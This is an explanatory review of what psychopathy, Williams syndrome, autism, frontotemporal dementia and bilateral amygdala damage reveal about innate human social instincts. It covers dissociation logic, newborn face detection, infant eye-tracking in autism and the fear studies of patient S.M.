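# What psychopathy, Williams syndrome, autism and brain damage reveal about human social instincts

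## How can unusual social behaviour reveal what is innate?

Human social instincts are reactions and motivations toward other people that are built into the brain by the genome rather than learned from living among others. Nearly everyone warms to a friendly face, winces at a cry of pain and grows uneasy when a stranger stands too close, so watching ordinary people does little to show which reactions are innate and which are learned.

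A small number of people differ from most people in one part of their social life. Some do not fear strangers. Some fully understand that another person is suffering but feel nothing about it, and some are considerate for fifty years and then stop caring about others. Researchers cannot ethically destroy part of a person's brain or delete part of a child's chromosome to see what happens, but illness and genetic changes sometimes have these effects. Scientists call these cases natural experiments, and they are among the best evidence available on what the social instincts are and whether one can change without the others.

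### Drives, and what people learn under them

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint from the Astera Institute, describes these instincts as innate reactions and drives that underlie compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice. On this view, the genome contains something much simpler than friendship, perhaps a circuit that makes friendly attention feel good, and friendship develops from it through learning. A toddler who enjoys attention learns that smiling brings it, later that jokes do, and later still that keeping promises does. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, an introduction to a series of essays on the brain and artificial intelligence, describes innate drives as the brain's reward function, a machine-learning term for a rule that scores how good or bad each moment is so that a system can learn. This is a hypothesis about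 the brain, but the distinction between innate drives and learned behaviour is useful even to someone who doubts the details.

Shaking hands is a habit, detecting sarcasm is a skill, and believing that one ought to give to charity is a value. Two people with identical drives who are raised in different countries will develop different habits, skills and values. A change to one drive in infancy may also change a dozen skills, because the child practises different things. This second effect causes most of the difficulty in the field, because a clinician who meets a twelve-year-old sees the drive mixed with twelve years of its consequences.

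Empathy can mean two different things. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks, whether or not one is moved by it. A skilled con artist, for example, needs strong cognitive empathy but benefits from having little affective empathy.

### The people in question

S.M., a woman whom researchers identify only by her initials, has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a hereditary disorder with a few hundred recorded cases. In S.M., it destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that links sights and sounds to emotional reactions. She is known for showing almost no fear, including the ordinary wariness that keeps people at a distance from strangers.

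Williams syndrome comes from the loss of 26 to 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* reports that it occurs in about 1 in 7,500 births, while *Incidental Diagnosis of Williams Syndrome in an Adult With Recurrent Hypercalcemia* gives a range down to 1 in 20,000. The second paper also notes that geneticists located the missing region only in 1993, so some older adults probably have the syndrome without knowing it. A genetic test confirms the diagnosis. People with the syndrome tend to approach strangers as if they were friends, but *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* notes that being sociable is not the same as being socially competent.

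Autism begins early in development, and variants in many genes contribute to it. Estimates of its prevalence range from about one in a hundred people worldwide to about three in a hundred American eight-year-olds, partly because some countries look for it more thoroughly than others. Clinicians diagnose it from behaviour, looking for differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour, narrow interests or unusual responses to sound, light and touch. Autistic people often engage with others less or in unusual ways, and researchers disagree about whether a weaker desire for company explains this.

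Psychopathy is a personality pattern whose central feature is harming other people without feeling guilt or being moved by their distress. It has no single known cause and is not a separate official psychiatric diagnosis. Assessors usually score it from an interview and the person's records using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items and a maximum score of 40. North American researchers commonly use a cutoff of 30. Perhaps 1% of adults or fewer qualify, and the proportion among prisoners is many times higher.

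Psychopathy is not a sensible label for children or adolescents, so researchers speak instead of callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion. Parents and teachers rate these traits on questionnaires, and a few children in a hundred score high, depending on the cut-off. Twin studies suggest that genes contribute substantially to the traits. Since 2013 the American psychiatric manual has let clinicians record them as part of a diagnosis of conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent aggression, theft or rule-breaking.

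In behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, nerve cells die in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually starting between the ages of 45 and 65. It is rare, affecting roughly 15 to 20 people per 100,000 in that age group, and only a minority have a mutation known to cause it. Neurologists diagnose it from a change in behaviour and then look for shrinkage on a brain scan. Families often notice that a previously considerate person has lost interest in how anyone else feels.

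### Two statistics

Much of the evidence on these conditions compares group averages, usually by effect size, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a person from their group's average). If one group averages 60 on a friendliness scale, another averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10 in both, the effect size is (60 − 50) / 10 = 1, which psychologists count as large. Even with an effect this large, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 62 per cent, and a randomly chosen member of the less friendly group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the friendlier one about a quarter of the time.

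Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that is statistically attributable to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If callousness correlates at 0.7 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the simplest formula doubles the gap to give a heritability of 0.6. This assumes that both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings. The figure describes variation across the population, so it does not mean that 60 per cent of any one child's callousness came from genes.

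Heritability does not measure innateness either, although people often use the words interchangeably. Genes cause people to develop five fingers on each hand, but most of the variation in how many fingers adults have comes from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. A twin study would barely detect an instinct that everyone shared equally. Heritability is relevant to why some people lack a typical reaction, which is one reason the unusual cases deserve so much attention.

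### From a case to a component

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, compare the abilities a patient has lost with those the patient has kept. A patient who loses ability A but keeps ability B shows a single dissociation. If a second patient loses B but keeps A, the two cases together form a double dissociation.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes the textbook pair of cases, which comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could not store new events in long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the theory of the day, in which all information passes through a short-term store before reaching the long-term one, and H.M. had lost the later stage. Another patient, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury but learned new material normally. When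 the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about K.F., he told his colleague that this was "theoretically impossible". The theory had to be changed to include a route into long-term memory that bypassed the damaged store.

The same reasoning carries over to social reactions. Here are some invented scores on two invented tests, each out of 100.

| Person | Wariness of strangers | Concern at another's pain |
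|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 80 | 80 |
| Anna | 40 | 79 |
| Ben | 78 | 42 |
| Carl | 60 | 78 |
| Dora | 35 | 20 |

Anna's results alone suggest that she has lost a component for wariness and kept a separate one for concern. They would also fit a single system that does both jobs, if wariness is more demanding and so suffers first under moderate damage. Ben's results rule this out. If one system did both jobs, whichever of them had more damage to it should do no better than the other on either test, but Anna does much better on concern and Ben does better on wariness.

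Carl does better on concern than on wariness and Dora does the opposite, but they are much weaker evidence for separate systems because Carl outscores Dora on both tests. Damage to one shared system could explain their scores if it were mild in Carl and severe in Dora, and if concern held up well at first as damage increased and then collapsed. Davies, following Shallice, concludes that the crucial comparison is between patients, each of whom must beat the other on one test.

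Even a clean crossover has other possible explanations. Both tests might draw on the same two components, with wariness depending more on one and concern more on the other. Or there may be no components in the relevant sense. Shallice describes two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse pattern, yet nobody would infer two visual systems from this. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that researchers have produced double dissociations in artificial neural networks that have no separate parts of this kind. Davies replies that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate components, but that scientists never needed it to. They choose the best explanation available, and a double dissociation makes separate components more likely.

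*Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits* reports 28 people with dyslexia and normal attention, and 27 with attention deficits and normal reading. This is quite strong evidence for a modest conclusion, that whatever the underlying mechanisms, neither problem can be merely a by-product of the other in all of these people. Researchers studying social instincts can hope for a similar result, in which some people have an impaired fear of strangers but normal concern for others, and other people have the reverse.

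### From a component to something innate

Even if the adult mind has separate components for wariness and concern, the newborn may not have had them. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent much of her career arguing that many of her colleagues were far too quick to infer innate components from adult ones. In *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*, Karmiloff-Smith (2001) pointed out that an adult patient's brain had decades to specialise before the injury, so the divisions in it may be a product of development.

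Separate visual pathways for identifying and locating objects could develop from a small initial difference plus experience. Some researchers inferred that evolution had laid down the two pathways in advance, because adults with brain damage can lose one ability and keep the other. But Karmiloff-Smith (1998), in *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, described a simulated network in which two channels received identical input and differed only in how quickly their activity changed. With training, the fast channel came to represent where objects were and the slow one what they were, though neither had been assigned that role.

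Research on Williams syndrome shows that adults' abilities can be a misleading guide to what infants can do. Infants with the syndrome noticed when a picture of two objects became a picture of three, while infants with Down syndrome of the same age and mental level did not. Among adults, however, people with Down syndrome do better at arithmetic than people with Williams syndrome.

Other researchers think she overstated the case. The dispute is about whether one part of a developing mind can fail while the rest develops normally, an assumption called Residual Normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith called this assumption unsupported. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) replied that the available evidence favours it, and that no developmental disorder had provided evidence of a fundamentally different mental architecture.

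This dispute matters less for social instincts, because Karmiloff-Smith was arguing against ready-made modules for higher abilities such as grammar. She accepted innate starting points as long as they were simple and did not begin as dedicated, finished systems. A social drive, in the sense given earlier, is close to that, since it is crude, appears early and has wide effects later on. Her criticism does rule out inferring an instinct from an adult's test scores alone. The inference also needs evidence from infants, or from a cause that acted before any learning.

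### How good is each experiment?

A focal lesion in an adult is the best evidence when the question is whether a reaction depends on a particular part of the brain. The brain was ordinary until the damage, and the lesion gives causal evidence, whereas a brain scan of healthy people gives only a correlation, as *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* notes. But a lesion can show only that the structure is necessary for the reaction, not that it is sufficient, as *Are emotional states based in the brain?* stresses. It can also destroy a learned association as easily as an instinct. S.M. does not quite fit this category, since her damage probably arose in childhood and her brain had years to adjust.

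A known gene deletion, such as the one that causes Williams syndrome, is better suited to studying what is innate because it is present from conception, before any learning, and a laboratory test can show who has it. But the deletion acts throughout the brain. Brains in Williams syndrome are about 20 per cent smaller than usual, with neurons of abnormal size and density in many regions. They therefore cannot be treated as normal brains with one part missing, and a missing gene is not necessarily the gene "for" whatever behaviour is unusual.

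Frontotemporal dementia is better than either of these for comparing the same person before and after damage, because the person has lived a whole ordinary life first. However, the damage spreads and has no clear starting date, so several brain regions may be failing at once by the time of diagnosis. The disease therefore provides good evidence about what maintains social behaviour in adults, but poor evidence about what babies are born with.

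The weakest design studies people who were diagnosed by their behaviour, as with autism, psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits. If researchers select people because they show little guilt, finding that they show little guilt is not new evidence. The same label may also cover several different causes. These groups are large, though, with thousands of participants, which is enough for twin studies and for tests that played no part in the diagnosis.

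### Where the reasoning can fail

Very few people have lost both amygdalae, so much of the evidence comes from one patient, S.M. Generalising from her means assuming that her mind had the same basic organisation as everyone else's before the damage, and that nothing particular to her life explains her behaviour. Pooling patients would help, but no two lesions are identical, and *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* warns that a group average may describe only some of the patients, or none of them.

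Other deficits can also make unusual social behaviour hard to interpret. Karmiloff-Smith gives the IQ range in Williams syndrome as 50 to 65. If someone in that range says they would happily talk to a menacing-looking person in a photograph, they may feel no fear, or they may have misjudged the face or misunderstood the question. Careful studies therefore include a comparison group of the same mental age, or one with another syndrome that causes a similar level of disability.

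Compensation is harder to control because it hides what researchers are looking for. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) defines it as whatever improves a person's outward behaviour while the underlying deficit persists. Some adults with dyslexia read at a normal level but do badly at naming pictures rapidly, and they slow down more than other readers under a time limit. An autistic adult may likewise handle a conversation by recalling rules about conversations. So two people can behave identically with very different deficits, and good performance on an untimed test is weak evidence that the usual process produced it. Karmiloff-Smith similarly found that people with Williams syndrome scored in the normal range on standard face tests, but at chance on items that required them to perceive the face as a whole.

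A behaviour can be missing even when the drive behind it is intact. For years, S.M. had seemed unable to feel fear. But *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* reports that she and two other people with damage to both amygdalae had panic attacks after inhaling carbon dioxide. One explanation is that earlier experiments had used threats that people see or hear, whereas the gas sets off alarm from inside the body. If that is right, the patients could still feel fear, but sights and sounds no longer triggered it. Likewise, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* found no substantial drop in patients' willingness to empathise on two behavioural tasks, even though other studies had found them less accurate at empathising.

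A child who stays at the edge of the playground may not want company, may want it but be afraid, may find the noise unbearable, or may expect rejection after many failed attempts to join in. All four look the same from a distance, but only the first is a missing social drive.

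## Are humans born looking for faces and eyes?

A drive toward other people is of little use unless the brain can tell when a person is there. Biologists call a simple innate mechanism for detecting members of one's own species a conspecific detector. Researchers look for one in newborns, who have had almost no time to learn what a face is. Most researchers now agree that newborns turn toward face-like patterns, but they still disagree about whether the mechanism is specific to faces, where in the brain it is, and how much the rest of social development depends on it.

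### What chicks suggested

The leading theory began with research on chicks. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, which is called filial imprinting. In the laboratory, chicks will imprint on nearly anything larger than a matchbox, including a red box or a blue ball. In the wild, they imprint on their mother, so something must guide the learning.

*The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes how Gabriel Horn and his collaborators studied what attracts chicks without any learning. They raised chicks in the dark and then offered them a stuffed hen alongside objects made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks preferred the head and neck, as long as the parts were in the right arrangement, though the head of another bird species attracted them just as well. Damage to one region of the forebrain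 severely impaired a chick's learned preference for a particular object but did not affect this unlearned preference. Horn's group concluded that chicks have two separate systems. One turns the chick toward anything hen-like, and the other learns about whatever the chick is then looking at. The first system does not need to send the second any information about hens, because pointing the chick's head in the right direction is enough.

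In 1991 Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed that human infants work in much the same way. The innate mechanism, which they named CONSPEC, makes newborns orient toward face-like patterns but contains no information about any particular face. The learning system, CONLERN, consists of circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that gradually specialise in faces because CONSPEC keeps the infant looking at them.

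### From three blobs to an expert

Newborns see only coarse detail, so they see a face as a pale oval with dark patches where the eyes and mouth are. CONSPEC responds to roughly this pattern by turning the baby's eyes and head toward it. In an ordinary home the pattern is nearly always a real face, often that of someone feeding or holding the baby, so turning brings a face into the centre of view. As the baby sees many faces over weeks and months, the circuits in the cortex that process them specialise. Infants become better at telling apart the kinds of face they see often than the kinds they rarely see. The face areas of the cortex do not reach their adult organisation until after the age of ten.

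On this theory, the process could fail at several points. If the detector were missing, an infant would show no interest in faces from the first day. If the detector worked but the eyes did not follow it, the infant would register faces without studying them. Adults can also lose part of this step. S.M., the patient without a working amygdala, tends not to look at the eyes in a face. An infant might also begin normally and go wrong at about two or three months, when the cortex takes over control of looking. Or the system might work but the infant might see too few faces. By the age of ten, all of these children could be poor at reading faces, and a face test at that age would not distinguish them, even though only the first lacks an innate detector.

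### What newborns do

In the classic test, an experimenter slowly moves a pattern across a newborn's field of view and measures how far the baby's eyes and head follow it. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns preferred simple face-like patterns, confirming earlier reports. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, notes that researchers have seen the preference within minutes of birth, and that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show one too. Most developmental psychologists had rejected the idea of innate face knowledge, largely because infants of one and two months did not prefer faces in experiments. According to the two-process theory, those experiments found no preference because they did not engage the older brain systems that control orienting.

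Three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth may be enough to attract a newborn, but the contrast matters. Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2005) showed newborns drawings and photographs of faces in normal and reversed contrast, and the babies preferred the upright face only when its features were dark against a lighter background. This preference makes sense for a face detector, because eyes and mouths are set back into the face and fall into shadow when light comes from above.

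In 2002, Farroni's group also found that newborns look longer at a face whose eyes are directed at them than at the same face with its eyes turned aside. This result is the main reason for thinking that humans are born looking for eyes as well as faces. But Johnson and colleagues think a detector for a blurred face pattern could account for it, without any separate knowledge of eyes or of what a gaze means. In their view, the same detector could direct attention toward a face when it is far away and toward the eyes when the face is close.

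Even an hour-old newborn has had some time to learn, so Vincent Reid and colleagues (2017) tested fetuses. They shone three points of light through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy and watched the fetuses on ultrasound. They reported that the fetuses turned toward the lights more often when these formed an upright, face-like triangle than when the triangle was upside down. Other researchers have published objections to the methods, and *Face processing in animal models* suggests only that the preference might already exist before birth. Caution is reasonable because skin, muscle and fluid scatter light, which makes it hard to know how much of a triangle reached the fetus. The lights were also bright spots on a dark background, the opposite of the contrast that newborns preferred in Farroni's experiment.

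### Is it really about faces?

Some researchers think newborns are drawn to faces only because faces happen to have visual properties that immature eyes and brains respond to. An early version of this idea, the "sensory hypothesis", held that newborns prefer whatever is most visible to them, and that faces contain the right mixture of coarse and fine detail. It lost support when experimenters showed newborns patterns with equal amounts of detail and found that the arrangement still affected their preferences.

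Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and their colleagues proposed a later version that has held up better. They suggested that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, meaning those with more elements in the upper half of a bounded shape. A face is top-heavy because it has two eyes above one mouth, but so are many shapes that look nothing like a face. Because carers often lean over the cot, an infant with this general bias would see enough faces to become an expert on them without a built-in face detector.

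The contrast results are hard to explain on this view, because a simple preference for top-heavy shapes should not depend on whether the elements are darker than their background. The bias also depends on how the elements fit within the border of the shape, so it is more complicated than a preference for things in the upper part of the visual field. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months infants still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, which the review links to their growing experience of real faces. Other researchers have credited newborns with much richer abilities, citing a preference for attractive faces, but Johnson and colleagues think that blurred face patterns could explain these findings too.

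The two accounts differ less than they seem to. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a 2022 review, considers what each predicts for newborns who saw mainly masked faces during the pandemic. CONSPEC should still respond because the eyes are visible, and the top-heavy bias should usually still respond because the upper half of the face has more visible features. Both sides accept that something unlearned biases newborns toward a pattern that, in a normal nursery, nearly always belongs to a person. They disagree about whether evolution selected this bias because it finds faces. The disagreement matters little for the question of innate social drives, since either mechanism would supply the same faces to the learning system. It would matter more to an engineer trying to copy the mechanism, because a preference for top-heavy shapes would be triggered by many more objects that are not people.

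### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two research groups have deprived infant macaque monkeys of faces to see what the brain does without them, an experiment nobody can do on children.

Yoichi Sugita (2008) reared infant macaques for six months to two years without letting them see a face. The monkeys still preferred faces to objects, but they did not prefer monkey faces to human ones. Some then saw human faces for a month, and afterwards could tell individual humans apart far better than individual monkeys. Others saw monkey faces for a month and showed the reverse. This is almost exactly what the two-process theory predicts, since it holds that a crude preference for faces needs no experience, while expertise depends on which faces the animal sees.

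Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) also raised macaques without sight of faces, but got a different result. Brain scans showed that the monkeys had patches of cortex that responded to hands, which they had seen constantly, but lacked the face patches that other monkeys develop. When the monkeys looked freely at pictures, they tended to look at hands instead of faces.

The absence of face patches is consistent with the two-process theory, since CONLERN needs faces to learn from. The looking behaviour is harder to explain. Human newborns' tendency to follow face-like patterns fades by about four months, so a detector that found no faces while it was active may have left no trace by the time of testing. But then Sugita's monkeys should have lost their preference too. With so few animals in either experiment, the safest conclusion is that expertise with faces depends on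 seeing them, while the evidence for a lasting preference without experience is mixed.

### Where is the detector?

Johnson and Morton placed CONSPEC below the cortex, because a newborn's visual cortex is immature and has little control over where the baby looks. Their main candidate was the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. It corresponds to the region thought to be responsible for chicks' preference for hens. Simion and colleagues tested the idea indirectly by covering one of each newborn's eyes and showing face-like patterns to either the outer or the inner part of the other eye's field of view. The babies preferred the face-like patterns only in the outer part, which feeds relatively more strongly into the route through the colliculus.

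Recordings from monkeys at first seemed to fit. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) found that 216 of the 605 neurons they recorded in the colliculus responded to the pictures shown. The neurons responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and blurring the images made no difference. Many researchers therefore proposed a fast route from the eye straight to the colliculus and then to the amygdala, bypassing the cortex.

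Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, tested this route directly. They recorded 222 neurons in two macaques that viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and level of detail. The neurons responded more to faces than to anything else within 50 milliseconds of a picture appearing, whereas the face areas of the cortex take 80 to 100 milliseconds. A computer could use the neurons' activity to tell faces from other pictures with 80 per cent accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92 per cent at 100, where guessing would give 50.

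Then they injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay through which most signals from the eye reach the visual cortex. If the colliculus got its information about faces straight from the eye, its response should have survived. Nearly all its visual responses disappeared, both to faces and to everything else. The work appeared in *Neuron* in 2024. So in adult monkeys the signal apparently travels from the eye to the early visual cortex and then back down to the colliculus. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, write that only about 10 per cent of the connections leaving the eye go to the colliculus.

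This is strong evidence against the direct route in adult macaques. It is much weaker evidence about human newborns, whose brains are wired differently from those of adults, and the finding from the outer visual field still needs an explanation. The evidence also can't settle whether the preference is innate, because the monkeys had presumably seen faces all their lives. A simple simulation of the early visual cortex by Yu and colleagues is relevant to the rival view. It had filters for edges of different sizes and orientations but no units for faces, yet a program that learned how to weight the filters' outputs could separate faces from other objects about 80 per cent of the time. A face detector can therefore be little more than the right set of weights on general-purpose visual signals. It is still unknown whether genes or experience set those weights in infants.

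The same group has since found that silencing the colliculus makes face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex less selective, mainly between 70 and 140 milliseconds after a picture appears. This resembles the tutoring that Johnson and Morton proposed, but it was found in adults and happens within a fraction of a second. Richard Krauzlis, who leads the group, has suggested in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that the circuit may drive the development of face recognition, and that faults in it might contribute to autism. No recordings from infants yet support either suggestion.

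### Eye-looking in infants who later receive an autism diagnosis

If CONSPEC were missing in autism, autistic children should look at faces and eyes less from the start. Clinicians rarely diagnose autism before the age of two, so researchers record the younger siblings of autistic children as infants. About a fifth of these siblings will be autistic too, and researchers return to the early recordings once they know which ones are.

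*Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (Jones and Klin, 2013) reported on 110 infants, 59 of them siblings of an autistic child. The infants watched videos of a woman behaving as a carer would, while a camera tracked their gaze at ten ages between 2 and 24 months. Clinicians assessed them at age three and found that 13 had autism. Because only two of these were girls, the main analysis compared the 11 autistic boys with 25 typically developing boys.

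At two months, the boys later diagnosed with autism did not look at eyes less than the other infants, contrary to what Jones and Klin had expected. Between two and six months, the share of viewing time that typical infants spent on the eyes rose by about 3.6 percentage points a month, while in those later diagnosed with autism it fell by about 4.8 points a month. By 24 months, the autistic children were looking at eyes about half as much as the typical children. Those whose eye-looking fell more steeply tended to have more severe social difficulties when their outcomes were assessed. The correlation was −0.75, although in so small a group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.93. Siblings with some signs of autism but no diagnosis were in between the two groups.

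If this is right, the detector works at first, and the trouble begins at about the time the cortex takes over. In autism, then, the face instinct would be present but its effects would not last. This would not settle whether the decline comes from a weaker pleasure in company, as the social motivation theory of autism proposes. But the study started at two months, not at birth, and it rests on 11 boys. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2021) follows an earlier study by several of the same researchers, which found that newborns with an autistic sibling differed from other newborns in their preferences for social patterns. Most such newborns will not turn out to be autistic, so this result does not contradict Jones and Klin's, but it leaves open the possibility of a difference at birth.

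Later studies support the general picture better than the exact dates. *Sensory–movement underpinnings of lifelong neurodivergence*, a 2025 review, cites several teams that found that infants later diagnosed with autism look at eyes at least as much as others in the first few months. Rutherford and Gürcan (2025), in *Preference for Eyes Decreases in the First Year of Life*, reported that preference for eyes fell in infants with autistic relatives. *Early Warning Signs of Autism*, a systematic review from March 2026, describes the early signs as changes over time rather than fixed deficits, but some of the studies it covers found little difference between the groups at six months and a decline only later.

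How much infants look at a face also depends on what the adult is doing. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 127 siblings and 49 other infants in which an examiner tried to engage each baby in five ways. The 21 infants later diagnosed with autism looked less at her face than the others did when she called to them or tickled them, but no less when she sang, played peek-a-boo or showed them a toy. In another live experiment, with 169 infants, the babies looked more at an adult's face after the adult looked straight at them, and neither the size nor the speed of this response was related to a later diagnosis. So it seems unlikely that infants with later autism have simply stopped noticing faces. Some of them may find unpredictable contact harder to handle, and a video of a woman talking may reveal this difficulty better than a familiar song does.

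### From a laboratory finding to a diagnostic test

By their second year, the differences are large enough to help with diagnosis. Jones, Klin and their colleagues built an eye-tracking test for children aged 16 to 30 months. HealthDay (2023) reports that in the first study, of 719 children, the test identified 81.9 per cent of those whom experts diagnosed with autism and correctly ruled out autism in 89.9 per cent of the others. A replication in 370 children gave similar results.

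The team then ran a trial at six American sites, in which the clinicians and the people running the eye-tracking did not know each other's conclusions. According to Epocrates' *Eye tracking tool may aid in early diagnosis of autism*, the test identified 71.0 per cent of the autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in 80.7 per cent of the rest. Where the experts were certain of their diagnosis, the figures rose to 78.0 and 85.4 per cent. EarliPoint Health (2026), which sells the test, says the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, has cleared it.

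Nearly half of the children in the trial were autistic. At that rate, about three in four children with a positive result would be autistic. But if clinics gave the same test to all toddlers, and three in a hundred were autistic, only about one positive result in ten would be correct. The trial was not designed to test the general population. It also cannot show that reduced eye-looking causes autism, since by 16 months a difference in looking could just as well be a result of autism.

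### How much of eye-looking is genetic?

John Constantino and colleagues (2017) measured how toddlers aged 18 to 24 months watched videos of social scenes, and compared twins. According to *The developing visual system*, the correlation was 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Identical twins also tended to move their eyes at the same moments. The most heritable features were the time spent looking at the eyes and at the mouth, which also differ in autistic toddlers.

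The doubling formula for heritability gives 2 × (0.91 − 0.35) = 1.12 here, which is impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. The formula assumes that the effects of genes add up, so either some genes act in combination, which would make fraternal twins less alike than expected, or one group's figure is off by chance. Genes clearly have a large influence, but the exact percentage is not reliable. A separate twin study of five-month-olds put the heritability of the preference for eyes at 57 per cent.

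Eye-looking can be highly heritable without being an instinct, and the genes behind it may not act on anything social. They might affect how quickly an infant shifts attention, or how uncomfortable it finds a bright, moving face. Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements*, found that partly different genetic influences shape how infants view abstract and naturalistic social scenes, so even "looking at people" may not be a single inherited trait. An infant who looks away may therefore differ from others in something besides its interest in people. This complicates the interpretation of any measure of infant gaze, including the face preference that some researchers have linked to later callousness.

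## What does a person without a working amygdala lose, and what remains?

In adults, reacting appropriately to a face depends partly on the amygdala. The best-known evidence comes from S.M., who lost both of hers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how she responds to faces, strangers, snakes, horror films and inhaled carbon dioxide. Her deficits turned out to be narrower than the first studies suggested.

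### The disease and the damage

Urbach-Wiethe disease, which two Austrian doctors first described in 1929, usually develops in people who inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. It thickens the skin and vocal cords, which is why S.M. has a hoarse voice. In most patients, calcium also builds up in the temporal lobes, especially in and around the amygdala, but Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, describe a 19-year-old man with a genetically confirmed diagnosis and no significant calcification.

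S.M.'s lesions are unusually complete. They cover the whole of both amygdalae, the white matter just beneath them and part of a neighbouring region of cortex (Paul, Corsello and colleagues, 2010, *Does bilateral damage to the human amygdala produce autistic symptoms?*). Her memory, language and perception are normal and her IQ is 88, so there is little reason to think she misunderstands the tests. The calcium deposits that cause the damage typically begin to form at around age ten, and S.M. remembers feeling afraid before that age but not afterwards. Her recollection is weak evidence, but if it is right, she had about ten years of ordinary social learning before the damage.

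### Faces and strangers

In 1994, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that S.M. could recognise people from their faces but had great difficulty recognising fear in them. She also could not draw a frightened face, although she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones, as *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* recounts. A follow-up in 1995, *Fear and the human amygdala*, found that damage to only one amygdala did not cause this problem. In *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage* (1999), Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues found that nine patients with damage on both sides were worse than healthy people at recognising fear on average, but some scored normally, so amygdala damage does not always cause S.M.'s difficulty.

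S.M. also trusts strangers more than other people do. In *The human amygdala in social judgment* (1998), Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio showed photographs of unfamiliar people to S.M. and two other patients without working amygdalae, and asked how approachable and trustworthy each person looked. All three patients gave higher ratings than the comparison group, and the gap was widest for the faces that most people distrusted. But when the researchers described people in words, the patients judged them normally. So they knew what sort of person deserves distrust, but an untrustworthy-looking face did not make them wary. Lacking the wariness that most people feel does not make them worse judges of character, since first impressions from photographs are often wrong.

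S.M. is also comfortable when a stranger stands very close to her. In 2009, a team at the California Institute of Technology had a woman walk towards S.M. from 4.7 metres away and asked S.M. which distance felt most comfortable. She chose 34 centimetres on average, measured from chin to chin, compared with 76 centimetres for 20 healthy people. None of them chose a distance as short as hers on any trial. When someone stood nose to nose with her, making eye contact, she rated her discomfort at 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. She gave the same rating when a man she had never met, who was secretly working with the researchers, stood abnormally close while talking to her. He rated his own discomfort at 7, even though he knew the encounter was staged.

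S.M. knows that other people need more space than she does. She said she did not want to make the experimenter uncomfortable. When the team asked her to place the experimenter where most people would prefer, she chose 47 centimetres, which was further away than her own choice but still closer than most people prefer.

The amygdala may contain an instinct for personal space, or, as the team pointed out, it may be needed only to learn, through unpleasant encounters, that closeness can end badly. The likely timing of S.M.'s damage does not settle the question, because the amygdala might also have stored whatever she had learned by the age of ten. Dureux, Zigiotto and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala*, found that damage to other parts of one temporal lobe also changes how much space people keep.

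### Snakes, a haunted house and a diary

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) was the first systematic test of whether S.M. could feel fear herself. The researchers first took her to an exotic pet shop, although she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. There, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and had to be stopped from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. Asked why she wanted to touch something she knew to be dangerous, she said she was overcome with curiosity.

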